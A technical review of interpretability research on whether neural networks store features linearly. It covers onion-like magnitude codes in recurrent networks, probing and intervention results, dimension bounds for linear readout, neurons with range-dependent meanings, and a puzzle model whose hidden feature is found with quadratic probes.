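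The onion intervention worked for 83 per cent of lists at size 48 and 87 per cent at size 64, where neither linear intervention had got above 1 per cent. Extra flexibility does not explain the difference, because at size 64 the onion intervention has 2,176 adjustable numbers, while the rotation search has 2,016 for the rotation alone and also learns which dimensions belong to which position.

As a control, the researchers fixed both γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21 per cent. With these values, the scale is g + b + j, which still changes with position, but only linearly. The learned token vectors can stretch or shrink that line separately in each unit, so in principle the control allows almost any scale that is linear in position. The low accuracy is therefore evidence that these GRUs need a scale that curves, as exponential decay does.

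The intervention tests writing to the hidden state but not reading from it, because the researcher supplies both the old token and the new one. Csordás and colleagues prove that the edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention on the onion features. But the replacement vector comes from the learned dictionary, whereas the subspace tests copied the network's own activations from another list.

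### What the probes could read

The researchers therefore also trained several probes to recover the list from the final hidden state. The table shows the results for 64-unit networks. The last column is for control networks that did not receive their own outputs during decoding.

| Probe | Network trained with feedback (%) | Network trained without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
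| Ordinary nonlinear | 4 | 95 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 98 | 100 |

The networks trained with feedback repeated the list correctly 97 per cent of the time using only their state and the tokens they produced along the way, so the state did contain the list. But the ordinary nonlinear probe did almost as badly as the linear one on these networks, and a researcher who compared only those two scores could easily have concluded that the list was missing.

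The ordinary probe has difficulty because it must predict every position at once. In the toy model, a symbol's coefficient can take 512 values when the list has nine positions, and a probe that read the last position from this coefficient alone would need to learn every boundary between those values in a single pass. Peeling instead repeats one simple step nine times. A wide enough probe could represent the answer, but training may not find it.

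The onion probe has the peeling procedure built in and uses a small classifier with one hidden layer to pick the token to remove at each step. The classifier first normalises the state, so the faint tokens near the end of the list are about as large as the strong ones at the start. The researchers found that normalising was not essential but made the probe much faster to train.

The recurrent probes were new GRUs that the researchers trained to decode the hidden state. When the probes received their own outputs as inputs, which makes them equivalent to the original network, they got 98 per cent of lists right, so the decoding is easy to learn with feedback. Without feedback, they got only 25 per cent right. Csordás and colleagues conclude that decoding an onion representation without feedback is impossible. That is too strong if they mean that no decoder could compute it, because the onion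 probe receives only the hidden state and does its own feeding back internally. A recurrent probe could in principle learn to do the same, although these did not.

The percentages must count whole lists, because random guesses at single tokens would be right more than 3 per cent of the time. The linear probe could therefore have read many tokens correctly despite its low score. A probe that got 43 per cent of tokens right, independently at each position, would get only about 1 per cent of these lists entirely right. Under the onion account, a linear probe should read the first token fairly well, since that token has the largest scale. A breakdown by position would test this directly, but the researchers give only overall figures.

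The gap between the probes shrank in larger networks. At size 128, the linear probe decoded 31 per cent of lists and the ordinary nonlinear probe 55 per cent. At size 256, the linear probe decoded 89 per cent and the nonlinear probe 98 per cent, and at size 1,024 both decoded at least 99 per cent.

### Networks without feedback

A linear probe could score low for more ordinary reasons than an onion representation. 64 units may be too few to store a list in a linearly readable form, or the probe may have had too little training. The search for subspaces might also work badly in small networks.

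To check, Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that received a blank token at every output step instead of their own previous output, so they could not use that input to peel off a token. At size 64, these networks still learned the task perfectly, and the linear probe decoded 89 per cent of their lists. Copying subspaces for pairs of tokens worked 95 per cent of the time. This rules out the more ordinary explanations at that size, because the number of units, the task and the methods were the same, and only whether the network received its own outputs differed.

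The control is much weaker at size 48. Without feedback, those networks averaged 88 per cent on the task, with large differences between runs. The linear probe decoded 31 per cent of their lists, and the better of the two linear interventions worked for 18 per cent. The failure of the linear methods on 48-unit networks with feedback could therefore be partly due to the methods themselves. The case for an onion representation is strongest at size 64.

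Two other results from these networks make the main tests harder to interpret. At size 64, copying pairs succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for copying single positions, and the researchers take this to mean that the networks store pairs. But a network can only use the last token to look up the next one if it receives the last token, and these networks never do. The linear probe also succeeds while reading each position separately. A more likely explanation, at least in part, is that the positions overlap somewhat and the pair test is easier to pass.

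The onion probe also decoded 96 per cent of lists from these networks, even though their code was linearly readable. A high score from the onion probe is therefore a sign of an onion representation only if the linear probe fails on the same states. The onion intervention was more selective. It worked for only 41 per cent of lists in these networks at size 64, compared with 87 per cent in the networks with feedback.

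### Why the onion intervention also works on large networks

The onion intervention stops being selective in larger networks. It succeeded for 95 per cent of lists at size 512 and 94 per cent at size 1,024, although those networks keep each position in its own linear subspace. In the networks without feedback, its success rate rose from 41 per cent at size 64 to 76 per cent at size 128 and 98 per cent at size 1,024. The intervention's success is therefore not proof that a network has an onion representation.

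Csordás and colleagues call the result surprising and offer an explanation based on the gates. In every network with feedback, the gates start open and close in order as the list goes on. In a large network, a unit whose gate stays fully open until the third token and then closes abruptly stores only that token, so its correct scale would be 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. The onion formula cannot produce this spike, because an exponential plus a straight line makes a smooth curve that bends in only one direction. But the formula can give each unit a different curve, and the researchers suggest that hundreds of these curves together can approximate the sharp pattern well enough.

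The approximation does not have to be very good, since the network outputs whichever token has the highest score. The form of the edit also helps, because adding a vector for the new token and subtracting one for the old token works for any state that is a sum of vectors, one for each combination of token and position. A linear code with separate subspaces is such a sum. The onion formula also requires that a token's vectors at different positions differ only by the scale in each unit, which becomes easier to satisfy as the number of units grows.

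The researchers offer the explanation as a hypothesis. One test would be to compare the scales the intervention learned with those the gates produce. The networks without feedback offer some indirect support, because they may close their gates in any order, and the intervention worked less well on the small ones.

Several results together support an onion representation at size 64. Linear probes and linear interventions fail on the networks with feedback but work on otherwise similar networks without it. The onion intervention works on the networks with feedback but fails on those without it, and it also fails when its scale cannot decay exponentially.

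### Replications and extensions

No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on newly trained GRUs. Lee and colleagues collected evidence for and against linear representations up to 2026, and they list the onion representation only for the 2024 GRUs. Some later descriptions overstate the scope of the finding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to experiments on recurrent networks and "reduced-scale LLMs", but Csordás and colleagues trained no language models. They suspected that the same code could arise in LSTMs, state-space models and transformers, but did not test this.

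The study by Momeni and colleagues of an LSTM that repeats English words is the closest thing to a follow-up. They reran the main interventions, changing a single sound in every case, which makes the comparison fairer. When the edit turned a real word into a non-word, copying one position's subspace never worked, copying pairs worked 17 per cent of the time, and the onion intervention worked 63 per cent of the time. When the edit turned a non-word into a real word, the success rates were 10, 23 and 90 per cent.

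When both words were real, the linear interventions did better, with copying one position working 57 per cent of the time and copying pairs 70 per cent. The onion intervention worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The LSTM had trained only on real words, so it may have completed familiar words from partly successful edits. With non-words, the version of the intervention that includes a rotation also did better, improving from 72 to 87 per cent, when the researchers excluded targets with three-sound sequences that never occur in the training words. The 2024 experiments could not have shown this effect because they used lists of random tokens, which have no rules about which sequences can occur.

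In the LSTM, a scale that changed linearly with position worked for 66 per cent of edits, about the same as the full onion formula at 65 per cent. In the small GRUs, the linear-scale control had worked for only 21 per cent. The LSTM results are therefore evidence for a code that depends on scale, but not for exponential decay in particular. Nearly all of that code was in the memory cell, since editing the cell alone worked almost as well as editing the whole state, and editing the output vector alone never worked.

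Momeni and colleagues did not train linear probes on the LSTM's states, so it is not clear that a linear readout would fail on them. On the GRUs with 256 units, a linear probe mostly succeeded even though copying positions mostly failed. The rotation of each sound's direction in the LSTM could also make distant positions easier to tell apart linearly.

In the same study, the researchers looked for shrinking scales in the human brain, using recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people who were listening to sentences. The change in activity from one speech sound to the next became smaller later in a word (a rank correlation of −0.38), even among sounds that were about equally predictable. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and it does not show that the brain uses the size of the change to track position.

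State-space models also carry a fixed-size state from step to step, but the most relevant work on them addresses a different question. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) studied how recurrent networks determine when to stop. Dräger trained simple recurrent networks and linear state-space models, each with 128 units, to repeat a list of eight symbols two, three or four times. The models received no input while producing the output, so they had no feedback to peel with.

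Dräger's linear state-space models can't have used an onion representation that defeats linear readout. At each output step, the model multiplies its state by the same matrix and computes the output scores as weighted sums of the result. The scores at every step are therefore weighted sums of the state when output began. Dräger found that these models copied every test list correctly, so some linear readout of that state recovers every token. The argument does not extend to newer state-space models such as Mamba, whose updates depend on the input and which receive their own outputs when they generate text.

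A test for other networks could compare the position vectors that McCoy and colleagues fit to hidden states. These vectors would be nearly multiples of one another in a network with a pure onion representation, as in the toy model, but would point in different directions in a network with a separate subspace for each position.

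## Whether the onion representation breaks the hypothesis, and what a network gains from it

Csordás and colleagues present the onion representation as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store all their features as directions. Lee and colleagues also list it as one. Whether they are right depends on the definitions of "linear" and "feature", because a network can write an onion representation by addition but cannot read it with a weighted sum.

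### Addition without intensity

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah defined a linear representation as one in which features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity.

In the toy model of the onion representation, each token's scale is 0.4 times the one before. If the features are statements such as "a is first" and "a is second", their vectors are a and 0.4a. The state for the list (b, a, a) is b + 0.4a + 0.16a, which is exactly the sum of its features' vectors, so addition holds. Scaling fails, because multiplying the vector for "a is first" by 0.4 gives the vector for "a is second" rather than a weaker form of "a is first".

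The code works only because a token is either present or absent. If a feature could take any value between 0 and 1, the state 0.4a could mean either that a is fully present in second place or that it is 40 per cent present in first place, and no decoder could tell which.

Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. He was not confident that it belonged in the definition. The onion representation fails this condition too.

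He wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense, it would be "back to the drawing board", and even the meaning of a network's weights would be in question. That seems too pessimistic for this code. The output layer's weights still have a plain meaning, since they score each symbol as the next one to output. Researchers can also still edit a list by adding vectors, though they can no longer read the later tokens in one step.

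Lee and colleagues take another definition from Park and colleagues. It has three parts, each about pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, such as whether the second token is a or c.

| Condition | Does the onion representation meet it? |
|---|---|
| All such pairs differ within one shared subspace | Yes. Changing the second token from a to c always adds 0.4(c − a) |
| A linear probe can measure the concept | No |
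| Adding a vector can change the concept | Yes, if the vector has the right length |

Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles, can unify the three conditions. In the onion representation no inner product does so, because parallel vectors stay parallel however one measures angles.

### What counts as the feature

A defender of the strong hypothesis could describe the toy onion as linear by choosing different features, as Nanda did for Othello. Suppose each symbol has an urgency, meaning how soon the network must output it. In a list without repeats, the symbol with urgency 1 comes next, the one with urgency 0.4 comes after it, and symbols with urgency 0 are not in the list. A weighted sum recovers every urgency exactly, a longer vector means greater urgency, and the output layer picks the most urgent symbol.

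This description is much less useful when tokens repeat. The urgency of a is 0.56 in (b, a, a) and 0.624 in (b, a, a, a). The difference of 0.064 determines the fourth output, but it isn't recognisable as a degree of urgency. A researcher still has to peel off the first three tokens to find the fourth.

Smith anticipated this kind of defence in a comment on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noting that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis and that this defence was common. The new variable in Othello let a linear probe read the whole board. Urgency does not let one read the whole list, so the onion representation is a fair counterexample if the features are the tokens at each position, which the task requires the network to remember. Lee and colleagues' table gives the nonlinear feature as "token position", but a linear readout cannot recover which token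 occupies a position.

### Parallel vectors

Garg and colleagues' distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility fits this case closely. The toy state's representation is linear because the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token-position pair present. It is not linearly accessible, because the vectors for the same token at different positions are parallel.

If a readout for "a is second" gives the value x for each unit of a in the state, it gives x when a is first and 0.4x when a is second. The readout needs x to be near 0 and 0.4x to be near 1, which is impossible. Adding an offset does not help, because the readout with the smallest worst-case error then gives 1/2 for every list and is always wrong by 1/2.

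Garg and colleagues prove that features can be read linearly even when their vectors are nearly, but not exactly, parallel. The weights for reading one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all the other features. When the vectors are nearly parallel, these weights must be larger, which amplifies noise.

This matters for trained GRUs. Csordás and colleagues describe a token as having the same direction at every position, but the direction can change if the units shrink at different rates. Take a state with two units, h₁ and h₂, and a token that adds the following amounts:

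| Where the token appears | h₁ | h₂ | 10(h₂ − h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column detects the token in second place perfectly. But independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each unit becomes noise of about 0.7 in the readout, which makes it almost useless. More units with more varied rates would help. Linear probes almost always failed on the 64-unit GRUs, so any differences in rate between units were evidently too small or too noisy.

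### Why linear reading needs more dimensions

Garg and colleagues' bounds give the cost of linear accessibility in general. Suppose a network stores m features, at most k of them are active at once, and a linear readout must recover every feature's value to within ε. Their proof shows that random directions are enough if the number of dimensions is about

4k² ln(m) / ε²

The k² comes from interference between the active features. In the worst case their errors all have the same sign, so each must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow as (k/ε)². The logarithm accounts for the pairs, among all m features, that overlap much more than is typical.

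For a million features and ε = 1/2, which is enough to distinguish 0 from 1, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions when 10 features are active and about 88,000 when 20 are active. For nonlinear decoding, the number of dimensions is proportional to k ln(m/k), which rises only from 115 to 216. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies these figures, so only their growth is comparable.

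The nonlinear decoder needs fewer dimensions because it estimates all the features together. Among all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed state, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Interference causes no error here, because the chosen values must reproduce the whole state.

One might hope to avoid the k² by choosing directions more cleverly than at random, but Garg and colleagues prove that this can save little. Their argument uses a table of the overlaps between every feature's readout weights and every feature's vector:

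1. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each readout has to detect its own feature. The rank of the table, meaning the number of independent rows, is at most the number of dimensions.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. With too few dimensions, every group of about m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
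3. So many interfering pairs cannot spread out evenly enough to be harmless. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of pairs, implies that at least one feature's readout suffers this much interference from 2k others.
4. At least k of those 2k features push the readout in the same direction. When all k are active, the total error exceeds ε.

The same lower bound holds when features are only present or absent and the readout applies a threshold. It also holds when the weighted sum passes through an increasing function, such as those commonly used in neural networks, because the function never reverses the order of two scores.

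*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that seems to contradict this. Two rarely active features can share one dimension if one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. A unit that outputs only the positive part recovers the first feature's value, and a unit that outputs the size of the negative part recovers the second's. The share of variance these units miss falls to zero as the features become rarer, whereas a linear decoder always misses at least half.

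Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of k active features, while Shi and colleagues average over inputs, so collisions matter less in their analysis as they become rarer. Shi and colleagues also measure how well a decoder recovers the amount of each feature. A threshold on the activation is enough to detect which feature is active, unless both are.

Even the guarantee for nonlinear decoding does not cover the onion representation. Suppose the state is 0.4a, which means that a is second. A decoder that minimises the total of the feature values would read this as "a is first" with a value of 0.4, rather than "a is second" with a value of 1, because 0.4 is the smaller total. Peeling gets the right answer because it also uses the fact that each token is either fully present or absent.

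### What a small network gains

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion representation to a shortage of dimensions. A code with one direction for each combination of symbol and position would need 300 directions by their count (30 symbols and nine positions actually make 270), but the state has only 64 dimensions. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol, and these can all be perpendicular to each other in 64 dimensions or even 48.

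The general formula's guarantee is useful only when the number of features is very large, so it can't settle whether 270 linear features fit into 64 units. With nine features active at once and ε = 1/2, the formula requires about 7,300 dimensions, though 270 would be enough to give every feature its own axis.

Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, recounts a proof of a limit on how much of a stream of numbers a linear recurrent network can remember. If we add up the fraction of the variance that a linear readout recovers at each delay, the total is at most N for a network with N units. A list of nine tokens, each one of 30 symbols, contains 9 × 29 = 261 independent quantities, because 29 numbers determine which symbol is present. By the same counting, a linear readout of 64 units could recover at most about a quarter of the variance of these quantities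 on average.

But repeating a list requires only that the right symbol get the highest score at each position, which is easier than recovering every quantity accurately. The 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback did this with a code that linear probes could mostly read. So 64-unit networks had enough dimensions to do the task without an onion representation, and those that used one did slightly worse. At 48 units, the networks with feedback did better than those without it, so saving dimensions may matter at that size.

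Feedback probably explains more at 64 units. Picking the winning symbol is the nonlinear step of peeling. With feedback, this step happens outside the hidden state, so the network only has to learn how much to subtract. Without feedback, it would have to pick the winner within the same few units that store the list.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may face similar pressure, because they represent far more features than they have dimensions. But a shortage of dimensions can also lead to codes that linear readouts handle well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents counts from 1 to 150 along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in its average state across counts.

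Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, and a single direction would not distinguish the counts well enough. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct. A linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model stores the count along a single line.

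### What favours linear codes

Computation does not require linearly readable features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the right answer, even though the code is designed to be hard to read at every step. But the method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of extra computation may push learned systems towards simpler codes.

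Training may also favour linear codes. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of next-token prediction. Each token corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal or male, and the preceding text settles some of them and leaves others open. The model learns one vector for each text and one for each token, and multiplies the two to score the token.

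If the text makes clear that a ruler is male, the probability of "queen" should be close to zero. The model can approach zero only by making the gap between the scores of "king" and "queen" larger and larger. With this kind of loss, gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, so "king" minus "queen" becomes parallel to "man" minus "woman".

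In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between such differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Jiang and colleagues also found some weaker alignment in Llama 2. Their theorem about gradient descent covers only part of the training problem, and their model looks up a separate vector for each text instead of computing it with a network.

This argument is compatible with the onion representation. It concerns what the output layer must read to predict the next token, and an onion representation makes that token linearly readable at every step. Later tokens do not affect the current prediction as long as their scores stay lower than the next token's, so the argument does not require them to be linearly readable.

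Interference in recurrent memory is a more direct pressure. Sharma trained small recurrent networks to repeat a stream of numbers after a fixed delay. A linear network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. If the state is a single number, so is the matrix, and all past inputs lie on one line at different scales. This is like an onion representation with the newest input largest, and a linear readout cannot separate the inputs.

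With two dimensions, the matrix can rotate the state as well as shrink it. Sharma found that the best arrangement was then a spiral, in which each input rotates as it fades. The rotation reduces interference between inputs of different ages, and the shrinking keeps the error bounded on long streams. The LSTM that repeats English words also combined rotation with shrinking.

The best arrangement changed when Sharma replaced negative outputs with zero and made nonzero inputs rare. The networks then packed most of the inputs they needed into one half of the space, where there was almost no interference. This supports the idea that how a network reads its memory affects how it stores information. In the repeat task, however, inputs are not rare in time, because a token arrives at every step.

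### Features that take up little variance

Even when a network stores two features linearly, one can be much harder to notice. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 bits. The network had to report the value of one bit, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. It did both perfectly on new strings. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

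Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, which spreads the related activity over different patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the patterns of its four input bits. Features present in only 10 per cent of the data also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it.

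These results are only indirect evidence that training favours linear codes. Both features must be linearly readable in the layer studied, because the output layer computes weighted sums of that layer's activations. The experiments show that simple features usually account for more of the variance, but not that networks avoid nonlinear storage. There were also exceptions, such as one type of image network in which shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

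A feature with little variance can matter as much to the output as one with more. Adding or subtracting a vector for either feature could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features with strong signals and overlook others that the system also uses.

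The toy onion is an extreme case. The variance due to each token is proportional to the square of its scale, so each token accounts for 16 per cent as much variance as the one before. In a list of nine random tokens, the first accounts for 84 per cent of the variance and the second for 13 per cent. The other seven together account for less than 3 per cent, although the network has to output all nine.

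## One direction with several meanings, 2021 to 2026

In the onion representation, the size of a token's vector encodes the token's position in the list. A single neuron might work similarly, representing one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave some reason to suspect this in 2021, when they found that a direction in BERT could seem to have different meanings on different datasets. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among those that turned researchers away from studying individual neurons.

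Researchers usually work out what a direction means by reading the texts with the largest projections on it. Suppose legal texts project between 2 and 4 on some direction, and sports reports project above 4. A researcher whose dataset contains both will label the direction "sport", while one whose dataset has no sports reports will label it "law". Each label correctly describes part of the range. But a direction with no meaning could produce the same disagreement, because some texts always have the largest projections, and in a dataset with few topics those texts will probably be similar.

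Even a direction that does have several meanings may not defeat a linear readout. It depends on how they are arranged:

| Arrangement | Example | What detects each meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | Below −2 means law, above 2 means sport | One threshold for each |
| Nested | Above 2 means a ship, above 5 means the Titanic | One threshold for each |
| Bands | Between 2 and 4 means law, above 4 means sport | One threshold for sport, two for law |

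Only the bands are difficult to separate with a single threshold. The four points on a line also form bands, and the feature is present in the middle one.

### Labelling each range separately

Early methods for labelling the units of image networks looked only at a unit's strongest activations, typically the top 0.5 per cent. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, labelled the rest of the range as well. They clustered each unit's nonzero activations by strength. For each cluster, they searched for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", that best matched the image regions where the unit's activation fell in that cluster. They scored each match by dividing the area that the concepts and the activation shared by the total area covered by either.

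Units often got different labels at different activation strengths, and the network used several activation ranges in its decisions. La Rosa and colleagues describe unspecialised activations and units that specialise progressively, responding to narrower concepts as their activation rises. This second pattern is the nested arrangement, which can be read using thresholds.

A label for a range is weak evidence by itself, because the search always returns a best match, even for a meaningless range. Longer formulas also raise the score. La Rosa and colleagues propose further checks, such as hiding everything in an image except the labelled concept and seeing whether the unit's activations in that range stay the same.

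In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models, using Llama 3.2 3B and fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Their datasets sort texts by sentiment, emotion or topic. They call each entry of a layer's hidden state a "neuron". For each neuron and each class of text, they computed the mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and assigned the class the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width.

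The activations for each class formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the neurons with the strongest activations, the curves for different classes often had little overlap. One Llama neuron responded mainly to technology news. Texts near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, texts near the top mixed technology with business, and texts near the bottom mixed technology with sport or world news. In a second neuron, business texts were in the middle of the range, with technology above them and world news or sport below.

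Neither neuron can pick out its middle topic with one threshold, but the two together can. As a simplification, give each topic a level of 0, 1 or 2 on each neuron:

| Topic | First neuron | Second neuron | 2 × second − first |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news or sport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Business | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the last column detects technology with a threshold at 1.5. Single neurons can therefore have bands even when the hidden state as a whole uses an ordinary linear code, so a researcher has to probe the whole state to find out whether the code is linear.

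Haider and colleagues also tried to remove a concept from a model by masking neurons. Masking entire neurons damaged the model's performance on other concepts. Masking a neuron only when its activation fell in the target concept's range reduced this damage by up to 25 percentage points, and by 14 in Llama. It also preserved or improved scores on a general knowledge test in most settings, but made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

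Range editing has a built-in advantage over masking the whole neuron because it leaves most other inputs alone. Suppose the neuron's activations for two concepts form bell curves of equal width whose means are two standard deviations apart. With τ = 1, the edit affects 68 per cent of the inputs with the target concept and only 16 per cent of those with the other. Masking affects all inputs with either concept. An edit that applied only above a threshold would also spare many inputs, so the result supports range editing as a tool but provides little evidence about whether the code is nonlinear.

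### A feature hidden on another feature's axis

A small text classifier from 2026 is a much clearer case. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published it as a competition. According to *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, the model predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, and one layer represents seven of them linearly. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain its geometry.

The model uses a fixed sentence encoder to turn the text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then predicts whether the text mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part, whether it is a question, and what its sentiment is. The layer under study has 64 units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

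One entrant trained a linear and a nonlinear probe for each feature. Both probes reached an AUC of at least 0.995 on seven features. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear probe scored 0.987, so the information was present. The entrant then tested explanations, starting with the simplest.

The entrant tested whether "country" was a combination of two other features, for example true exactly when one of "food" and "person" was true. They compared the country labels with the exclusive-or, the "and" and the "or" of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best of the 63 combinations matched the labels 51.2 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

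Because this test covers only the labels, it rules out that country is a combination of two other features, but not that the network stores country in a form that depends on another feature. Othello-GPT, for example, stores a disc's colour in a form that depends on whose turn it is.

Next the entrant assigned each point to the class with the nearer mean, which was right 49.5 per cent of the time. This could not have worked, because the points equally far from two means form a flat boundary. The rule is therefore another linear readout, and the linear probe had already failed.

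Vector length was more informative. Texts that mentioned a country tended to have shorter vectors, and ranking texts by shortness gave an AUC of 0.79. A pure norm code would have scored close to 1. The score was probably lower because squared length sums the squared projections on every axis, which mixes one informative axis with many uninformative ones.

**A curved boundary.** The entrant then fitted a quadratic probe, which computes the score

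s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric matrix that weights the squares and products of the activations, w holds ordinary linear weights, and b is an offset. With all 64 activations, A would have 2,080 separate entries. The entrant used only the eight directions along which the activations varied most, which reduced this to 36. The AUC rose to 0.973. Two directions were enough for 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

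**The shape of the boundary.** The eigenvalues of A describe the shape. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of A removes all the products, so that the quadratic part becomes λ₁p₁² + λ₂p₂² + … + λ₈p₈². Here pᵢ is the projection on the ith eigenvector and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue means that the score falls as the point moves away from zero in either direction. Codes that all defeat a linear probe leave different patterns:

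| Code | A quadratic score that is positive when the feature is present | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Four points on a line | 5 − p² | −1 |
| Disc inside a ring | 2.5 − x² − y² | −1 and −1 |
| Exclusive-or of two features | −xy | −1/2 and +1/2 |

In the puzzle model, seven eigenvalues were negative and one was positive. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next, so the code looked most like the points on a line. Measuring an axis in smaller units changes its eigenvalue without changing the code, so the entrant checked the main axis separately. It predicted country with an AUC of 0.944.

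The main axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the food linear probe's direction and at most 0.38, in absolute value, with any other feature's direction. Using only the squared projection onto the food direction, the entrant recovered country with an AUC of 0.976.

The sign of the projection thus indicates whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero indicates whether the text mentions a country (those that do lie near zero). The two features were independent in the data, with 365 to 386 texts for each of the four combinations, so the network was not using a correlation between them.

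Another entrant multiplied a projection by +1 or −1 depending on whether food was present, and then separated the country texts linearly with 93 per cent accuracy. The same check reveals the turn variable in Othello. It is quicker than fitting a quadratic, but the researcher has to guess the right second feature.

A third entrant described the code as a bullseye in a plane, where distance from the centre represents country and angle represents food and sentiment. One learned axis gave 94.7 per cent accuracy, two gave 97.3 per cent, and all 64 units gave 96.7 per cent. The second axis adds a little, and the two descriptions largely agree.

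The third entrant also tested whether later layers use the code, and found that they do. Moving a text without a country towards the centre of the plane changed the model's answer about country 82 per cent of the time, and moving a text with a country outwards changed it 99 per cent of the time. Each of the other seven answers changed about 1 per cent of the time. Replacing every text's position with the average reduced accuracy on country to 50 per cent.

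### How the puzzle model came to use this code

BlueDot introduces the model as an exception to the way most networks represent features. It says it trained the model to predict the eight features, but doesn't say what made one of them nonlinear. The model's structure suggests that the nonlinearity was deliberate. Linear probes could read country one layer earlier, one layer later, and in the same layer before its units replaced negative values with zero. Before that replacement, the linear signal was almost entirely in 53 units whose values were negative for nearly every text, so setting those values to zero erased it. The remaining 11 units kept only the bullseye. The third entrant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe at that layer.

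Ordinary training probably would not have produced this result. One entrant trained a similar network on the eight predictions alone, with three units of the layer restricted to positions on a sphere, and a linear probe on the full layer detected country with an AUC of 0.9996. A shortage of space does not explain the original code, because even the 11 active units of the layer's 64 would be enough to give each of the eight features its own direction.

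The puzzle is good evidence that a network can use a magnitude code and that a quadratic probe can identify it, but not that language models develop such codes when nobody is trying to create them.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to produce four behaviours in ordinary language models, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third. The first result conflicts with Olah's condition on scaling, and the second with his condition on addition.

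These vectors are arguably artificial, because gradient descent searched for vectors with exactly these properties. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders or from differences between averages are no more natural, and that vectors trained directly steer better. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a warning that doubling a steering vector's strength may change what it does. It is a weaker defence of conclusions about what models store, because a hidden state has room for a vast number of directions, and finding one that crosses four useful regions does not mean that the model ever puts four concepts of its own along it.

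### One main job for each sign

Evidence about the codes that language models develop in ordinary training comes mostly from their neurons, the units inside the feed-forward layers. In many current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is

a = u · g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The activation a is close to zero when g is large and negative, because the gate is nearly closed, and close to g·u when g is large and positive. In the second case, a has the same sign as u. The neuron adds a·w to the hidden state, where w is a fixed vector, so the sign of a determines whether some amount of w is added or subtracted.

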